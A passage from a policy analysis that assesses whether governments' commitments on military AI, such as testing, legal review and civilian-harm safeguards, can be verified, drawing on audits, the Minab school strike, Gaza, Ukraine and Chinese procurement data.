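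Testing is the clearest case so far. The Pentagon's independent Director of Operational Test and Evaluation office judges whether weapons work before they reach the troops. In May 2025, defence secretary Hegseth ordered deep cuts to it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, investigated the effects of the cuts in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). The figures below come from Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*.

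| | Before the cuts | After the cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian positions | 126 | 30 under Hegseth's order; 45 by September 2025 |
| Weapons programmes under the office's oversight | 265 in fiscal 2024 | 173 in fiscal 2025 |

The office also covered only 15 of about 110 programmes on a fast-track route to the field. Its staff warned that the armed services could use such routes to avoid legally required tests.

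*Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (Breaking Defense, 2026) quotes the GAO's conclusion that the cuts "constrain the depth and breadth of oversight". The remaining staff had more work than they could handle, and some were overseeing weapons they knew little about. One of the units that Hegseth's reorganisation abolished had dealt with emerging technologies. These changes matter particularly for autonomous weapons because the office's director has a representative in the working group that advises the senior reviewers under Directive 3000.09.

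The GAO audit found that fewer independent people are checking the Pentagon's testing, but it does not prove that the Pentagon has broken its promise to test. Some programmes left the list for ordinary reasons, such as finished tests or cancellation, and the GAO did not identify any faulty weapon that had reached the troops. The audit is still valuable to outsiders because it is about as close to the test files as anyone without a security clearance will get.

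The same audit found one clear breach. Congress had given the testing office 60 days from the enactment of a spending law to report on how the cuts affected its work, and by May 2026 the office had not done so. Auditors could establish this without inspecting a weapon. A duty to deliver a specific report by a set date is far easier to check than a promise to share information "where consistent with national security".

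Audits can also change what a ministry does. After an earlier GAO audit on AI strategy, the Pentagon accepted all seven recommendations addressed to it on strategy and collaboration. The GAO closed one of them after the department issued a new AI adoption strategy in November 2023. According to FEDweek, another GAO report found that the Pentagon had not assigned responsibility for defining and identifying its AI workforce. That workforce is not the same group as the operators of AI weapons, but a department that cannot list its AI specialists will struggle to show that the right people are trained.

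But the GAO can only make recommendations. In December 2025 it made 13 on how the Pentagon tests weapons, and it says the Pentagon fully agreed with seven. The GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026) reports that the Pentagon had 79 priority recommendations on all subjects in May 2025 and had carried out 17 of them about a year later.

### Legislators, inspectors, courts and information requests

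Legislators can ask questions that auditors have not thought of, but a letter from one senator, such as Gallego's to Hegseth, does not force a reply. According to NOTUS, the draft defence bill would also make the Pentagon share details of its AI safety tests with Congress. Price (2026) reports in *U.S. military forges ahead on autonomous weaponry* that Congress was still considering safeguards in late October.

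The Pentagon also has an inspector general, who can examine classified programmes from inside. In 2020 that office found that the department still needed a standard definition of AI and an accurate way to count its AI projects. Without a count, nobody can say what share of the projects has been reviewed. The position is not very secure, however, as President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general in January 2025, along with more than a dozen other inspectors general.

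Courts differ on whether they will review a military's choice of target. In 2010 a US appeals court declined to judge a missile strike on a factory in Sudan because it saw the choice of target as a political question. In 2022 a Dutch court held the Netherlands liable for bombing a compound in Afghanistan in 2007 because the state could not adequately show why it had considered the compound a military target. If other courts followed the Dutch reasoning, a ministry whose targeting software kept no usable records could be held liable for a strike it could not justify, which would give the commitment to "traceable" systems practical consequences.

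Freedom-of-information requests work best for policies, contracts and minutes. In 2019 the privacy organisation EPIC won a ruling that the US government's commission on AI and national security had to comply with the freedom-of-information law. Requests for test results or review files usually fail, since the law exempts classified material. Britain has a similar law, with an exemption for information whose release would harm defence. It also has a National Audit Office and active parliamentary committees, but their powers are limited. A House of Lords committee asked the government in 2023 to adopt a definition of autonomous weapons, and the government declined.

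China and Russia also have auditors, but none that is both independent of the leadership and free to publish what it finds about weapons. The office that audits China's armed forces belongs to the Central Military Commission, which commands them. Russia's Accounts Chamber can examine defence spending, but much of that spending is secret, and so are the findings on it. Neither country's parliament challenges the military in public, and a journalist who asked for the test record of a new drone might risk prison. North Korea has nothing comparable.

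NATO's auditors examine NATO's own bodies and their spending, but not its members' weapons. Checking whether a member keeps its promise under the six principles therefore depends on that member's own institutions.

Nearly all the documented failings in this area are American, mostly because the United States has the most detailed rules and an auditor that publishes its findings. Outsiders don't know how well China tests its weapons, so the shortage of documented Chinese failings isn't evidence that it tests them better.

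### Are the most widely shared commitments the easiest to check?

One rough test of whether the commitments that rivals share are also the ones outsiders can verify is to ask which of the twelve commitments the United States, China and Russia have all accepted in some form, in their own texts or by treaty.

| Class | Commitments in the class | Accepted in some form by all three |
|---|---|---|
| Public documents | 1 | None |
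| Outside observation | 1 | Deactivation |
| Granted access | 6 | Legal reviews, training, testing, accountability |
| Not checkable | 4 | None clearly; bias is doubtful |

Most of the shared commitments are moderately checkable. They are precise enough to leave evidence, but that evidence is in the government's own files. The easiest commitment to check is publishing a policy, and Russia has made no real promise to do that. The commitments that nobody can check are not especially likely to be shared by all three either. Bias is the doubtful entry because the CCW draft of December 2025, which the group had provisionally accepted, asked states to reduce it "as much as possible", and probably no state would object to that wording.

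A cynical explanation is that governments will accept any procedure as long as they can keep the records private. Another is that every competent army already trains its crews and tests its weapons, so these promises require nothing new. Both are probably true to some extent, and twelve rows are too few to show which matters more.

The result also depends on a generous reading of China's statements, which mostly give advice to "countries" in general. If only promises about a state's own conduct count, legal review is the only row that clearly applies to all three states. It applies to China and Russia through the treaty and to the United States through its own policy.

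Procedures tend to be easier to check than conduct in battle, because a procedure produces signatures and dates, while an attack may leave only wreckage. There are exceptions both ways. The commitment to an off switch isn't procedural, but a captured munition can show that the switch is missing. Senior approval is a procedure, yet outsiders had to rely on what a spokesperson chose to tell them until Congress demanded reports.

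## Which declared points are only rhetoric?

A commitment can be impossible to check and still change what an army does. Whether a declared point is only rhetoric is therefore a separate question, and three tests help to answer it:

- Opposite: would any state declare the opposite?
- Qualifier: does a qualifier or a vague word let the state decide whether the commitment applies?
- Conduct: has the state changed anything because of the commitment, or would it have to?

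A declared point is mere rhetoric if it fails all three tests, but failing just one is weak evidence. A promise not to attack civilians, for example, fails the opposite test because no government announces that it will attack them. Yet the rule behind that promise is among the most important in war, and some armies would have to change their conduct to follow it.

| Declared point | Would any state declare the opposite? | Can the state decide whether it applies? | Has conduct changed, or would it have to? |
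|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM states, 2024: military AI "should be ethical and human-centric" | No | Yes, nobody defined the words | No |
| Pentagon AI strategy, published in 2019: "leading in military ethics and AI safety" | No | Yes, the Pentagon judges its own lead | Not because of this phrase |
| EU: "human-centric" AI | No | The law that uses the phrase excludes military AI | Not for armed forces |
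| NATO: AI that is "responsible by design" | No | Mostly, since members "may choose" to use NATO's tools | Slightly, inside NATO's own projects |
| China, 2026: no AI arms race with other countries | Almost | Yes, China defines its own security needs | No visible change |
| Russia, 2025: its forces follow IHL | No | Partly, since Russia chooses its own forms of control | Yes, it would have to |
| US Directive 3000.09: senior approval for autonomous weapons | Plausibly, since most states have no such rule | Partly, through exemptions and waivers | Yes, named officials have to sign |

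The EU's AI Act lists the promotion of "human-centric and trustworthy" AI as one of its purposes. Later articles turn this into duties on testing and human oversight for, say, a company that sells diagnostic software to hospitals. An army has no such duties under the Act, so the same words are rhetoric when officials apply them to weapons. NATO's slogan could still gain some content if the alliance published its overdue certification standard.

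China's promise not to join a race does better on the opposite test than it first seems to, because at least one government openly says it is in one. In July 2025 the White House called its AI plan "Winning the Race". China's promise is therefore a real difference in declared policy, even though its wording would not stop China from building whatever it likes.

The American claim to moral leadership has become less credible. Defence secretary Hegseth told a gathering of generals and admirals that there would be "no more politically correct and overbearing rules of engagement", according to Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026). Loosening these rules is not necessarily unlawful, because they are often stricter than the law, but it is hard to reconcile with a claim to lead the world in military ethics.

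Russia's assurance is too specific to count as rhetoric, but the evidence from Ukraine suggests that Russia has broken it.

### Maven and the school in Minab

The best-documented test of American declarations is the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. US forces chose many of their targets with Palantir's Maven Smart System. The software combines satellite images, radar signals, intercepted messages and other data, then suggests what to attack, which unit should do it and with what weapon. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck in 38 days, or about 340 a day.

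The strike rate doesn't show how long anyone spent checking a target, because many teams work at once. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, called the time for review "exceedingly small" in O'Connor (2026), *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. The Pentagon has not published a figure.

On the first day, two cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026); other counts range from 156 to more than 170. The school shares a block with buildings used by the navy of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, which Just Security considers a lawful target. The building was once part of the base, and American records still listed it as such.

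Reports disagree about how much the software was to blame. A Bloomberg investigation, as summarised by EconoTimes, found that Maven had recommended the site and that some staff at US Central Command trusted its recommendations too much. In March, officials had called the strike "human error in wartime" and thought new technology was an unlikely cause, and Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* took the same view. These accounts are compatible, because people failed to correct the record and the software may then have passed the mistake on much faster than a human analyst would have.

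Other reports suggest that the information needed to prevent the strike was available. According to The Decoder, an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but the note was missed because two systems were not connected. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) recounts that, according to three CNN sources, the targeting platform contained repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, but officials ignored them for "expediency".

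In September the UN mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed war crimes in Minab and in a strike on a sports complex and residential area in Lamerd. The two strikes killed at least 178 civilians, according to The Korea Times' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026). "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would apply. Press accounts differ on the exact crime. *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026) quotes a sentence about "launching an indiscriminate attack", while EconoTimes refers to an attack on a civilian object.

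Even if the strike was a mistake, it could still have been unlawful. Lawfare explains that failing to keep lists of protected sites up to date could breach IHL, and that individuals who acted recklessly enough could be guilty of a war crime. Ynet's *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026) reports that the UN investigators found recklessness. The Pentagon had not released its own findings by 26 November, nearly nine months after the strike.

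### Gaza, Ukraine and Chinese procurement

The earlier example of an operator with 20 seconds per target is similar to what six Israeli intelligence officers described to the magazine +972 in April 2024. They said the Lavender system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. By their account, some officers spent about 20 seconds on a name, mainly to confirm the target was a man, although they knew the system was wrong about 10 per cent of the time. If that rate held for the whole list, up to 3,700 people were on it by mistake. The Israeli army denied that Lavender produces lists of people to attack. It called the system a database for comparing intelligence sources and said analysts must examine every target independently. Outsiders have not seen the records that would show which account is correct.

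In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence published its examination of a captured Russian drone, the V2U, and concluded that the drone could search for and choose targets by itself using a commercial processor. Ukraine has an interest in that conclusion, and the hardware doesn't show how often Russian troops let the drone choose. The most serious documented breaches involved drones with human pilots. In May 2025 a UN commission of inquiry found that Russian drone attacks on civilians in the Kherson region amounted to murder as a crime against humanity.

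Many Ukrainian drones use more limited autonomy. The pilot picks a target, and software steers the drone over the last stretch, so jamming cannot stop the attack. The CCW group's description would probably not cover these drones, because a person chooses the specific target.

Technical limits may explain some of this restraint. A Ukrainian drone maker, Matviyuk, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting catches less than half of targets because of camouflage. The same article gives older Pentagon figures for Maven, which identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time and less than 30 per cent in bad conditions, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. An army that keeps people in charge because the software is poor may stop doing so when the software improves, so its present conduct is weak evidence that it is acting on principle.

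The best public evidence for China is its military's purchasing. Researchers at Georgetown University's CSET studied 343 AI contracts that the Chinese military signed in 2020 and estimated that it was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. A later CSET study covered 2,857 AI-related contract notices from 2023 and 2024. The samples differ too much to measure growth, but both show that China is buying military AI on a large scale, as it said it would. They do not show a race, which would require evidence that China was buying in response to a rival.

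The table separates what each government has probably done wrong from what its own declarations allow.

| Case | Breach | Conduct the wording permits | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States in Iran | Probable failure to verify the target in Minab; no court has ruled | Software that proposes about 1,000 targets in a day | How long people reviewed each target |
| Israel in Gaza | None proven for Lavender itself | Very quick approval of names that software has suggested | The true error rate, and which strikes relied on the system |
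| Russia in Ukraine | Attacks on civilians by human pilots, on strong evidence | Drones that choose their own targets | How often troops use that mode |
| Ukraine | None documented for autonomous guidance | Software that completes an attack on a target a pilot has chosen | Whether newer drones already choose targets in combat |
| China | None documented | Buying AI weapons in any quantity | What the weapons can do, and who controls them |

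The governments' declarations on AI permit most of the AI use in these cases. They set no limit on how many targets software may propose and no minimum time for a person to check each one, so the governments could fight this way without breaking them.

### Do the safeguards still have staff?

Even a precise rule is close to rhetoric if nobody has the job of applying it. In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan to reduce harm to civilians, with 133 actions under 11 objectives. Its specialists help commanders confirm that targets are military and draw up "no strike" lists that include schools and religious sites (Michigan Public, 2026).

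The DoD Inspector General (2026) judged seven of the plan's objectives mostly complete and four partly complete in February 2025. By the end of that September, none was fully complete. Poor guidance from the plan's steering committee and slow hiring caused some of the delay. But in February 2025 senior officials had also proposed shrinking or abolishing the programme. Departments then stopped funding a database of civilian harm and lost or reassigned staff, although Hegseth had still not announced a decision 14 months later.

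| Staff | Before the cuts | After |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone working on civilian harm | Just under 200 | About two dozen, some part time |
| Civilian Protection Center of Excellence | 40 | 9 |
| Central Command's civilian-harm team | 10 or 16, depending on the source | 1 |
| Weapons-testing office, authorised civilian posts | 89 | 30 in June 2025, 45 in January 2026 |

The figures for civilian harm come from Defense One and The Intercept's *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026). The figures for the testing office come from the GAO and count authorised posts, but Military Times (2025) reported that 82 civilians and 12 military members worked there before the cuts. Hegseth said the office had "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that held up the delivery of weapons. The Pentagon also ended all the work an outside research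 institute did for the office, according to CBS News.

Military commanders thought the civilian-harm teams had practical value. When Hegseth polled them in early 2025, none chose to abolish the programme. Nine accepted a 65 per cent cut, the smallest he offered, and two asked to keep all of it. Central Command warned that losing the staff would bring "an increased risk of target misidentification". It said it needed at least nine people and had one when the war with Iran began.

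The civilian-harm teams were there to catch errors like the one at Minab, but the cuts did not necessarily cause the strike. Bloomberg reported that no civilian-harm specialist had assessed the site, but officials who ignored warnings in their own targeting software might have ignored a specialist too. One defence official told The Intercept that Hegseth's team would have sidelined even a fully staffed centre.

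The remaining staff have also turned to AI, developing an assistant that cut the time needed for civilian assessments by 97 per cent in an Army exercise. Several units have asked for it. The tool may well help, but its speed doesn't show that it is accurate, and somebody still has to find out what happened after a strike. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk lies in "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards". In May 2026, after US forces had fired 13,629 munitions, Central Command's chief, Admiral Brad Cooper, knew of one active investigation into civilian casualties.

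The Pentagon may reverse part of this. In April 2026 its policy chief, Elbridge Colby, proposed rebuilding the programme with 70 full-time staff, and the commanders supported the idea.

### Are pledges that nobody can check worthless?

The case against rhetorical points is that a government gains a reputation for restraint without giving anything up, and others may relax when they should not. Beijing Daily's Jin Liang, translated by Geopolitechs, writes that China and the United States both thought the 2026 REAIM text had little practical force and therefore little value, and that both feared rivals would sign and then cheat.

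Governments still act as if the wording matters. On the last day of the CCW talks in September, American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising a nonbinding text, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which cites The Washington Post. Each delegation had about ten legal experts. One provision they removed would have required people to review targets identified by AI before an attack. The diplomats presumably expected that provision to matter later, in a treaty or in an argument about a strike like the one in Minab.

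Defenders of non-binding pledges say these pledges shape training, procurement and later law. The Pentagon's plan on civilian harm partly supports this. While the plan was active, the Joint Staff revised eight manuals, including the one on targeting, and the centre trained 212 people. Congress required the centre by law, and in May 2025 the Pentagon asked Congress to repeal that law. The legal requirement is probably why nine people still work there. Wes Bryant, who used to run the centre's assessments, says the Pentagon keeps them mostly so it can claim to be following the law.

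The plan's detail also gave critics something to measure. It listed 133 actions with deadlines, so the inspector general could count the unfinished ones. In May 2026 Representative Adam Smith could tell the Army's leader, "You are in violation of the law right now", as Army Times (2026) reported. The phrase "responsible by design" is too vague to support a similar accusation.

The UN's voluntary norms for cyberspace have been tested for longer. In 2015 experts from 20 countries, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on 11 norms. One asks states not to damage other countries' critical infrastructure "contrary to" their obligations under international law, a qualifier that leaves room for argument. On 23 December 2015 the General Assembly called on all states to be guided by the norms. The same day, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. American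 prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over that attack and over NotPetya, malware that caused roughly $10 billion of damage worldwide in 2017.

So the norms did not restrain a government determined to attack. They have been more useful to states that wanted to comply. The Southeast Asian group ASEAN subscribed to all 11 in 2018 and later drew up a checklist for implementing them. The norms also make accusations easier. When Russia hacked the Viasat satellite network in 2022, the EU could point out that Russia had accepted the standards it was breaking. Such criticism is a mild penalty, though, and after more than ten years the norms are still voluntary, so they give little support to the hope that such pledges will become law.

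Military AI pledges may be harder to check than the cyber norms because victims have less evidence. The victim of a cyberattack has the damaged computers and can often trace the attacker, but after an air strike, only the attacker has the record of how software and officers chose the target.

Horowitz and Kahn see a more practical use for non-binding texts. They argue that armed forces mainly want to learn how to use AI safely, and that many are adopting it with haphazard policies or none. For a small army with no procedure for testing a targeting program, an agreed list of what to test would be useful even if no one abroad checked the results. The list would have to be specific, because officers can't act on a promise to be "ethical and human-centric".
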